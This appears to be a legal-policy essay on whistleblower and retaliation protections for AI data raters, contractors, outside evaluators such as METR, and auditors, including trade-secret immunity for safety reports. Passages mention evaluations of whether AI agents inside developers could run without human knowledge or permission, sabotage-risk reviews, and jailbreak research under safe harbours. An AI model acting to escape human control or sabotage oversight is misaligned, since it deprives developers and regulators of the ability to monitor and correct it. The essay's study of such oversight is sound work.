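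A GlobalLogic rater would be in a fairly strong position on this point, because Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded and GlobalLogic is its contractor. If the rater reasonably believed that Alphabet was misleading shareholders about the safety of its AI and told a federal agency, GlobalLogic could not lawfully fire them for it. But few raters see what a company tells its investors, and it is less clear that the Act covers self-employed workers.

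The existing statute gives some protection to employees of subcontractors as well as contractors on federal contracts, and Congress may extend it. In July 2026, the House passed H.R. 5578, which would replace "employees" with a broader category of "protected individuals", as *Senate Mulls Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors* explains. The Senate had passed a similar bill in May. The two chambers still had to settle their differences, including that the House bill omits contractors to the intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

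### A gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The pending U.S. Senate bill covers independent contractors. It forbids blacklisting them or retaliating against them in "the terms and conditions of work" they provide, so it should also forbid cancelling an assignment in retaliation.

However, the bill defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. A developer that hires a freelancer directly is therefore the employer. If it hires through a supplier, the supplier pays the worker, and the developer may not be an employer. A developer that told the supplier to remove a tester who had made a report could then argue that the ban did not apply to it. The supplier might say that it was only doing what its client wanted. That defence is weak if the supplier knew about the report, but it might not have known.

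The same definition affects internal reports, which the bill protects only if they go to someone at the worker's own employer. A rater employed by a supplier or staffing agency might therefore be unprotected if they told the developer's engineer responsible for the model, even though they would be covered if they went directly to Congress.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House discussion draft, uses the same definitions of a covered individual and an employer. Amendment 6115 to the defence bill also covers contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. AIWI and CARMA propose replacing "covered individual" with a broader "covered person", defined partly by the access someone has been granted. They would also protect people who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an instruction they reasonably believe would break the law. These changes would help define who may report,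 but Congress should also forbid developers from getting a supplier to retaliate for them.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

The EU's Whistleblower Directive comes closest to protecting contractors and data workers. Article 4 covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of "contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". The directive prohibits retaliation such as ending a contract for services early or causing loss of business.

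The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If a developer dropped a supplier because one of its raters had reported the developer to the AI Office, the supplier could have a claim. This gives suppliers less reason to silence their staff. But companies only have to open their internal reporting channels to their own workers, and can choose whether to include contractors. The directive is also of little use to labellers outside the EU, such as those in Nairobi.

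British law protects agency workers whose terms were largely set by the agency or its client. It treats whichever of them set the terms as the employer, and sometimes both. A developer that set an agency tester's hours and duties could therefore be liable for retaliating against that tester. The law usually excludes people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

Japan extended its Whistleblower Protection Act to freelancers without staff on December 1, 2026. Clients may not cancel a freelancer's contract, cut their pay or give them less work because of a protected report, and the protection lasts for a year after the contract ends. The criminal penalties introduced by the same amendments apply only to dismissing or disciplining employees. A report must generally concern conduct punishable under one of a long list of laws. Japan's main AI law has no penalties, so a freelancer warning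 about a dangerous model would have to connect the warning to an offence under another law.

The position of each group under the main laws is roughly as follows, assuming that the report meets the other conditions.

| Law | Self-employed contractor | Supplier's employee reporting on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Only if the ABC test makes them an employee | Protected from the supplier |
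| SB 53's right to report danger | Only if the ABC test makes them a covered employee | Probably not protected |
| New York section 740 | Protected, unless they employ others | Uncertain |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Only if the state's test makes them an employee | Uncertain |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Uncertain | Protected, if the developer is listed |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Protected | Protected from the supplier, but perhaps not from the developer |
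| EU directive | Protected | Protected |
| United Kingdom | Usually not, if they run their own business | Usually protected |
| Japan | Protected, if they have no staff | Protected from the supplier |

### Whether to include contractors

Legislators have some sensible reasons to hesitate to cover contractors. Employment law is hard to write for people who may have no employer, or several. A company can train its own managers not to retaliate, but it has less control over managers at a staffing agency. Including contractors could also be expensive, according to California's expert report.

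Companies also worry about leaks, because broader protection means that more people could disclose secrets and claim to be whistleblowers. A red-teamer who works for three developers in a year learns confidential information about all of them, and a labelling company may have thousands of people reviewing a model's answers. Many of these workers would also see only a small part of the system, so a rater who gets one alarming answer may not know that the developer has already fixed the problem.

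The worry that protecting contractors and data workers would expose secrets seems overstated, because developers have already given them access and a whistleblower law gives them no more. Most of the laws and bills discussed here protect reports to managers or the authorities, not to rivals or the press. A better objection is that these workers know little about the wider system. The reasonable-belief standard partly answers it, and employees in large companies may not see much of the system either.

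Excluding contractors from whistleblower protections also gives developers that want fewer reports of danger an incentive to assign their most sensitive tests to people on short contracts. Few companies would reorganise their testing for that reason alone, but they already have many other reasons to use contractors. The people left unprotected are often those least able to afford a lawyer. GlobalLogic's pay for generalist raters, for example, started at $16 an hour.

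Because workers' employment status can be uncertain, a law could instead protect anyone who learns of a danger through paid work on a model, whoever pays them, and forbid any company in the contracting chain to punish them or have them punished. The EU's whistleblower directive comes close to this. For internal reports, a developer could open its existing channel to suppliers' staff, which should cost much less than building a new one. OpenAI's policy instead generally sends contractors to their own employer first, but a small staffing agency is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a model's safeguards work.

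### The tester as a contractor

Suppose the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example, who told a government agency about the misdescribed test results, is on a six-month contract that the developer has renewed twice. The developer then lets the contract run out instead of firing the tester.

In California, a self-employed tester would first have to qualify as an employee under the ABC test. The two earlier contract renewals would help show this, as would any evidence that the developer set the tester's hours and methods. The tester could then claim protection for reporting the false statements, but would still have to show that the report contributed to the decision not to renew the contract. The earlier renewals and good reviews would help show that.

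In New York, the same tester would not have to argue that they were an employee, as long as they employed nobody themselves. They would normally have to raise the danger first with a supervisor, who could be the developer's manager in charge of the testing. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, they could go straight to a regulator and bring a claim directly against the developer.

If a staffing agency employed the tester, California's general statute would prohibit the agency from firing them over the report, but the developer could end the assignment and argue that the agency was the employer. The federal bill would leave much the same gap. In Dublin, the tester could bring a claim over the lost assignment whether they were self-employed or on the agency's payroll, because the directive's ban on retaliation is not limited to the company that pays them.

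## Third-party evaluators and auditors

Developers also use outside organisations to test their models and check their safety practices. These third-party evaluators may discover the same dangers as a developer's own staff. Most don't work for the developer, so it can't fire them, but it can punish them by cutting off their access, stopping them from publishing or giving the next contract to somebody else. If they are testing its product without permission, it can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

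### What each evaluator can lose

Employment law mostly protects people from their own employers, so it does little for evaluators.

| Position | What the developer can withhold or threaten | Why employment law offers little help |
|---|---|---|
| Testing organisation with an agreement | Access to unreleased models and internal data, permission to publish, any payment | An organisation is not an employee |
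| Individual member of its staff | That person's access, a future job, a lawsuit over confidentiality | The testing organisation is the employer |
| Statutory auditor | Fees and next year's contract | The auditor is a business that has lost a client |
| Researcher with no agreement | An ordinary user account, or a lawsuit for hacking or breach of terms | The researcher has no working relationship with the developer |

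The nonprofit METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it free tokens to use their models. Developers therefore have little power over METR's income but a lot over its access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR did not need a company's permission.

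Refusing payment makes METR more independent, but it could also leave evaluators with less legal protection. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act counts only those who pay a worker as the employer, so it would probably not cover a self-employed evaluator who tested a model without pay, unless a court counted free tokens as pay.

METR sorts confidential information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy is sensible because one leak could end METR's access, but it leaves a researcher who thinks METR has agreed to keep too much secret with few colleagues to consult.

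California's general whistleblower statute forbids METR to retaliate against a researcher who works in the state and reports lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also gives a right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but only to a frontier developer's own covered employees. An outside evaluator therefore lacks the right that a developer's safety specialist would have to report the same result. Federal trade-secret law gives some immunity to people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but not to people who report a lawful danger.

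The EU's Whistleblower Directive is better suited to evaluators because it covers volunteers and could give a testing firm a claim, like any other supplier, if a developer dropped the firm over a report by the firm's staff. But it would not usually protect a firm that lost its access for publishing an embarrassing evaluation.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators' agreements with developers determine much of what the public learns. When METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Later agreements let it publish, but some required the company to approve its reports.

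METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave up the right of approval for this pilot exercise, but each could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. Each could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information, in which case readers might never have known that it had taken part.

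METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy rather than for approval. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has an extra reason to judge unflattering claims weak. Whistleblower law can do little about this pressure, because it can exist without a company threatening anyone.

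Developers with formal control over publication do not always use it to censor. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions.

Anthropic has since adopted new terms, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Under these terms, a METR team would receive "employee-like access" and publish its results. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would instead see the information and share their evidence and reasoning. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in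 the company they evaluate.

The arrangement put six METR employees in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it could not veto their findings, but it could require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it would decide what information fell into those categories. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because those examiners answer to a regulator, and the bank cannot redact what the regulator reads.

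### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major report from this deeper access appeared on November 5, 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people, had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times.

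Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a right to redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories announced in October. The redactions removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

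Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the techniques behind it could make the danger worse. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

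The counterargument is that readers must trust METR's judgement on a question of great public importance. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that society cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, also pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is particularly useful for more experts to see the evidence when they do not yet agree on how to interpret it.

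Anthropic has a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but that reason does not explain why a government body should not see it in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would require disclosure despite the contract, but members of Congress would first need to know that there was something worth requesting.

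METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR could also publish criticism of Anthropic. In August, the public version of an Anthropic report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, which said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models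 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic dropped one planned check midway through METR's investigation, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have shown how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an evaluator cannot report findings on something it has not examined. A right to publish without approval is therefore much less useful if the developer can narrow the investigation midway.

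METR also disclosed two pressures on its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is reassuring, but a smaller organisation that depends on a single developer might find that harder.

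### Why employees may not speak freely to reviewers

Reviewers also depend on what a developer's employees tell them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists employee self-censorship among the practical obstacles to reviews, but also cites evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. Whether employees speak openly probably depends a good deal on what they think will happen to them afterwards.

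Employees may withhold criticism from evaluators even if no manager tells them to keep quiet. They may reasonably fear that their managers will identify them. With about fifteen interviewees, as in METR's assessment, a manager may be able to guess who supplied a critical detail even if the report gives no names. Employees who own shares may also worry that an unfavourable review will delay a release and reduce the company's value.

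Confidentiality clauses make the problem worse. A developer that invites a reviewer presumably allows its staff to answer questions, but they may not know what the permission covers. OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorised disclosures to third parties, so an engineer there could not be sure it was safe to volunteer a worrying result from a project outside the agreed scope. Homewood and colleagues expect that legal teams might oversee which documents reviewers receive and monitor their access to sensitive information. This can prevent leaks, but employees may be less frank if the company's lawyers are present.

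Most statutes do not list outside reviewers among the people who can receive a protected disclosure, so the law offers little reassurance to employees who consider speaking to one. Under SB 53, for example, a METR researcher is not among the people to whom a covered employee can make a protected report of a danger. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, which might include an auditor the company pays. It would be harder to argue that an unpaid evaluator works for the company.

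A developer could fix much of this before a review starts by telling employees in writing that they may answer any question within the review's scope and raise related concerns of their own, and that it will not try to find out who said what. Reviewers could interview people without managers or company lawyers present and keep the notes themselves. Legislators could add evaluators and auditors to the list of protected recipients and forbid agreements that stop staff from speaking to them. The SEC's case against KBR over its confidentiality statements for witnesses is a useful precedent.

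### Auditors in Illinois

Evaluators such as METR need a developer to invite them, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires every large frontier developer to have an independent third party audit it each year. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first state law to require such audits.

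The developer chooses and hires its own auditor, and would ordinarily pay for the audit. Listed companies hire their financial auditors in much the same way, which gives those auditors a reason not to upset a client they hope to keep. Illinois tries to limit this problem by requiring the auditor to be independent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

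Few organisations have both the experience and the technical knowledge to audit AI developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a large accounting firm could work with an evaluation organisation such as METR. The accounting firm would still have other clients if it lost the developer's business. METR knows more about the models, but it does not accept payment for its assessments and would have to change that policy to become a paid auditor.

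The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each failure and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls. The audit mainly checks compliance, not the quality of the developer's safety framework. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive a clean report, even if the auditor privately thought its models were dangerous.

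Officials receive the auditor's report through the developer, which has 30 days to release a redacted version with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that disliked an early draft could perhaps avoid the penalty by replacing its auditor, if the new auditor finished in time. Requiring developers to tell the attorney general when and why they dismiss an auditor would make this much less attractive.

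As Levi and colleagues describe it, the Act's ban on retaliation covers disclosures by employees, so it does not stop a developer from dropping an auditor over a harsh report. The auditor's staff have a little more protection because they are employees of the audit firm. If the firm told them to hide a violation, an employee who reported that instruction could be reporting the firm's own misconduct and might qualify for protection under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. The claim would be weaker if the firm had done nothing wrong and the employee reported only the developer's conduct.

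Illinois can already charge large frontier developers fees to cover administering the Act. The legislature could use a similar fee to pay for audits and let the state assign the auditors. Developers would still pay but could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. They would probably object that the state might assign someone who did not understand their systems.

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft, would use licensed auditors. An auditor that could lose its licence for a misleading report would have more at stake than one client's fee, which could help it resist pressure. But a developer might also threaten to complain to the licensing body, and a licence does not make up for lost business.

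Under the draft's whistleblower section, a self-employed auditor could have a claim if a developer ended the contract because the auditor reported that the developer had broken federal AI law. An audit firm could not, because it is not an individual. Its staff, like other suppliers' employees, might have no claim against a developer that asked the firm to remove them. Adding licensed auditors and their staff by name would close this gap.

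### Researchers without a contract

Some evaluators have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts to look for dangerous or discriminatory behaviour, often by trying to get around a model's safeguards. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid this, and a company's automated systems may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal.

Reid Southen, a film artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney while testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted characters. He later joined Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in writing *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A "legal safe harbour" would commit developers not to sue these researchers. A "technical safe harbour" would protect the researchers' accounts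 from suspension, either by having an independent body such as a university vet applicants or at least by providing a fair way to appeal.

The legal promise responds mainly to two American laws. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to access information do not break the law merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. But this policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias, for example, counts as security research.

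Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. It has an exemption for security research, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend another for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their platforms rather than from section 1201. If that is right, changing copyright law would not have restored Southen's account.

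Longpre and many of the same colleagues developed the idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which borrows from how software companies handle security bugs. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass reports to every developer affected, since a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. Developers would get more in return for their promises than under the earlier proposal, because they would receive usable reports and know how researchers were supposed to behave.

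Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Longpre's group compared seven companies in early 2024 and found that several had promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security flaws, but most had not clearly extended this to research on model behaviour. OpenAI widened its promise to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope was unclear. Anthropic has paid invited researchers to find jailbreaks. Such a programme lets participants attack particular systems, but it does not protect an uninvited researcher who finds something the company was not looking for.

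Supporters of safe harbours accept that the protection has limits. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it does not prevent legal action by prosecutors or by third parties whose data the researcher has exposed. It also does not help researchers test unreleased models, which they cannot access without an agreement. For information about those models, the public still depends on employees and contracted evaluators.

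### A workable protection for evaluators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported safe harbours for third-party evaluators. SB 53 once included a ban on using contracts to silence outside assessors, but lawmakers dropped it. Restoring the ban would be a good start, though evaluators also need protection from losing their access.

A law could let an evaluator publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. The developer could redact trade secrets and information that would help attackers, and the evaluator could say what kind of material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. METR's agreement already allowed this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also showed METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. An evaluator that sees both versions can judge whether the redactions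 mislead readers.

The larger change would be to send the unredacted report to a government body that must keep it confidential, and to let a neutral expert decide disputes over redactions. Under such a rule, officials could have read the evidence on bottlenecks and forecasts in METR's assessment without competitors seeing it. Developers would have to trust the government with their secrets and wait for the expert's decisions, so the law would need to set a short deadline for those decisions.

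The law should also stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access because of what the evaluator found. An agreement could set the length and scope of the evaluation in advance. If the developer ended the evaluation early or dropped an important check, it would have to give a reason, and the evaluator could disclose that this had happened. The developer could still remove an evaluator for incompetence or a security breach, but it would have to be able to prove the incompetence or breach.

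Suppose the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example, who found that a model could attack critical infrastructure, worked for an outside nonprofit. If the nonprofit's agreement with the developer had an approval clause, the developer could block the nonprofit's report and publish its own misleading account. Under these rules, the nonprofit could publish its conclusion, withhold the details of the attack, and send the full results to the government. The tester would also need a personal right to report the danger in case the nonprofit stayed silent to protect its access. That right should apply against both the nonprofit and the developer.

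Developers have good reason to worry about security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews also take up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, which a company with thousands of employees can spare more easily than a small one. Limiting the strongest duties to large frontier developers would spare smaller companies much of this work.

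The law could protect researchers without a contract from lawsuits over good-faith testing that stays within published rules, avoids other people's data and gives the developer reasonable time to fix serious flaws. Protecting their accounts from suspension is more expensive because the company needs staff to review appeals, and some criminals will pretend to be researchers. A developer could reasonably suspend an account while it checks, if it restores access to genuine researchers within days.

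## Disclosure of trade secrets and other confidential information

An employee, contractor or evaluator who reports a dangerous model may have to reveal the developer's confidential information. Laws against retaliation mostly limit what a company can do to a whistleblower's job or contract, and they do not always stop the company from suing over the disclosure.

### Which AI information is a trade secret

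American law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that software companies rely heavily on this protection because Supreme Court decisions have made software hard to patent, and copyright protects the exact wording of code rather than what the code does.

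A model's unpublished weights clearly qualify as trade secrets, and so do most unpublished training methods. It is less clear whether unpublished test results qualify. Detailed results probably do, because they could save a rival months of work by revealing which safeguards fail. The bare conclusion that a model can attack a power grid is less likely to qualify, because it would be of little use to a rival, even though customers and regulators would want to know it.

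Katyal points out that outsiders cannot check whether information is a trade secret without seeing it, so companies can simply claim that it is. A worker would be wise to expect this claim. Even if the worker could disprove it, an NDA might still cover the information.

### What a leak can cost

A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model whose weights fit on a portable drive. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring, and the developer cannot recover the copies. Test logs can also be dangerous, because the record of a successful cyberattack may contain working instructions for another.

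Some insiders do steal AI secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, he copied 1,255 internal documents, and prosecutors said he was working for or founding Chinese technology companies at the time. He faced up to 10 years in prison for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

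Under the statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, theft of a trade secret requires that a person intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and know or intend that the owner will be harmed. A tester who sends a regulator evidence of a dangerous model would not normally intend such an economic benefit.

Civil lawsuits are a more realistic worry than prosecution, because a company can sue without proving criminal intent. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that, according to lawyers, AI companies are increasingly using such suits against competitors and former employees. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok chatbot around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI.

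These disputes concern competition, and no AI developer appears to have brought a public trade-secret suit against a former employee over a safety report. That is mildly reassuring, but a threatening letter from a company's lawyers could silence someone without leaving a public record.

### The federal immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies bring trade-secret claims in federal court. It also created an immunity for whistleblowers, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. An individual is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure that meets these conditions:

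1. The individual makes the disclosure in confidence.
2. The recipient is an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. A disclosure can reach an official indirectly, for instance through a lawyer.
3. The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Because disclosures must be made in confidence, the immunity does not cover public posts or disclosures to journalists. It also appears not to cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends trade secrets to the EU's AI Office would probably have no immunity in an American court. The section does not mention technical experts either, which Katyal notes could cause problems if a lawyer needs one to examine the material. A lawyer trying to understand a model's test logs almost certainly would need one.

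The third condition covers suspected violations of any law, and the suspicion does not have to be correct. Katyal argues that this includes violations of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A tester who suspects that a company lied to consumers about its safety tests could therefore qualify, as could one who suspects a breach of SB 53.

The immunity protects any individual, including an outside evaluator's staff, but not the evaluation organisation itself. It applies only to trade-secret law, so a company may still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or taking its property. The section expressly gives no general protection for otherwise unlawful acts, such as accessing files "by unauthorized means".

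### Sealed filings and the duty to give notice

A separate rule lets a person include a trade secret in a complaint or other court filing if they file it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation over a report of suspected lawbreaking can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case. They must file any document containing it under seal and must not disclose it otherwise without a court order.

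Employers must either describe the immunity in any contract that governs the use of trade secrets or confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy document on reporting suspected lawbreaking. This requirement covers contracts with employees, contractors and consultants made or updated since May 11, 2016.

A company that fails to give notice loses the right to collect legal fees and exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing, from the person it did not notify. It can still sue that person for ordinary damages, so this penalty would do little to protect a researcher facing a claim worth millions.

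### Warnings about lawful dangers

The immunity covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law, which leaves a serious gap for AI safety. A tester who believes that a model is legal but dangerous cannot rely on the immunity when giving confidential test results to an official.

The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would only partly close this gap. The U.S. Senate bill would protect the tester's job and override an NDA that prevented the report, but it contains no immunity from trade-secret claims. It also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that revealing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful and that the tester therefore loses protection altogether. Courts should reject that argument, since many useful warnings about a model contain confidential information, but a tester who reports would bear the risk that they accept it.

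SB 53 leaves a similar uncertainty. Its ban on retaliation and gag clauses, as published by FindLaw, does not mention trade secrets. If a company sued a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger, the employee could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation and that an unenforceable confidentiality agreement cannot support a trade-secret claim. These are good arguments, but state law cannot simply grant immunity from a federal claim.

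Courts recognised a limited privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest before 2016, and it might still help whistleblowers. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, gives information relevant to public health or safety as an example of what the privilege may cover. Whether the privilege applies depends heavily on the circumstances, and that uncertainty was one reason Congress created the immunity.

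The tester's legal position improves somewhat, but only after the company retaliates. Retaliation for a protected warning is itself a violation of law, so the tester should be able to show a lawyer the relevant documents as part of investigating it. The rule on sealed filings also does not require the underlying report to be about lawbreaking.

Congress could fix the problem by extending section 1833(b) to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The tester would still have to report to an official or a lawyer, so the change would not protect anyone who gave secrets to a rival.

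### Unum and the burden of proving immunity

The first reported decision on the immunity went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum, whose lawyers interviewed him in September 2016 during an internal investigation into its claims practices. Security cameras then recorded him leaving the office with boxes and bags of documents, on a Sunday and again one evening. He also took a laptop, which he later returned. He said he had given the documents to his lawyer to investigate possible wrongdoing.

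In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade-secret claims. It treated whistleblower immunity as a defence that Loftus had to establish, and said it could not yet tell what he had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use it for anything else.

The court also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission. The order rested on Unum's claim for conversion (wrongly taking someone's property), which the immunity does not cover. The judge was particularly concerned about customers' health information and noted that Loftus had not filed a whistleblower suit.

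In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Peter Menell, a law professor whose work helped inspire the immunity, strongly criticised the decision. He argued that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, because even a case they win can be ruinous. He said that once an employee swears that they gave the documents only to a lawyer or official for a permitted purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. He also objected that the order could stop Loftus from giving evidence to the government.

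Menell's proposal seems better than what the court did. A sworn statement would help separate whistleblowers from thieves early on, and a company with evidence of a sale to a rival could still sue. The court was reasonably concerned about the health records, but it could have secured them without restricting what Loftus gave to investigators.

### Later cases and copied documents

Other courts have also tended to ask for more facts before granting immunity. Argos sued a former employee, Young, alleging that much of what he took was unrelated to his whistleblower lawsuit. The court declined to dismiss the claim at that stage, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense*. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen*, a federal court in Pennsylvania likewise sought more facts about what an employee had emailed to his personal account and why.

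The first successful use of the immunity came in 2018, in *Christian v. Lannett*. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that a dismissed manager had disclosed documents to a lawyer under a court order. The case is therefore a weak precedent for someone who has to decide alone whether to copy a file.

*FirstEnergy v. Pircio* is much more useful to evaluators and auditors. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which provided outside audit services to the Ohio energy company FirstEnergy. After news broke of a corruption case involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies said he had taken 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him, and that some were unrelated to his work.

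In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade-secret claims against Pircio before the companies could demand evidence from him. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer, which said that Pircio had shared the files only with the lawyer and, through him, with government officials. The companies suggested that Pircio might have had other motives, but the court held that impure motives did not matter when he had disclosed the files no more widely than the law allowed.

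The companies also argued that the immunity covered giving the files to a lawyer but not downloading them. The court rejected this argument because an immunity for disclosing information would make little sense if the whistleblower were liable for obtaining it. It added that the federal computer-crime law did not apply because Pircio had misused access he already had rather than hacking in. Someone who breaks into a restricted system would have a much weaker case.

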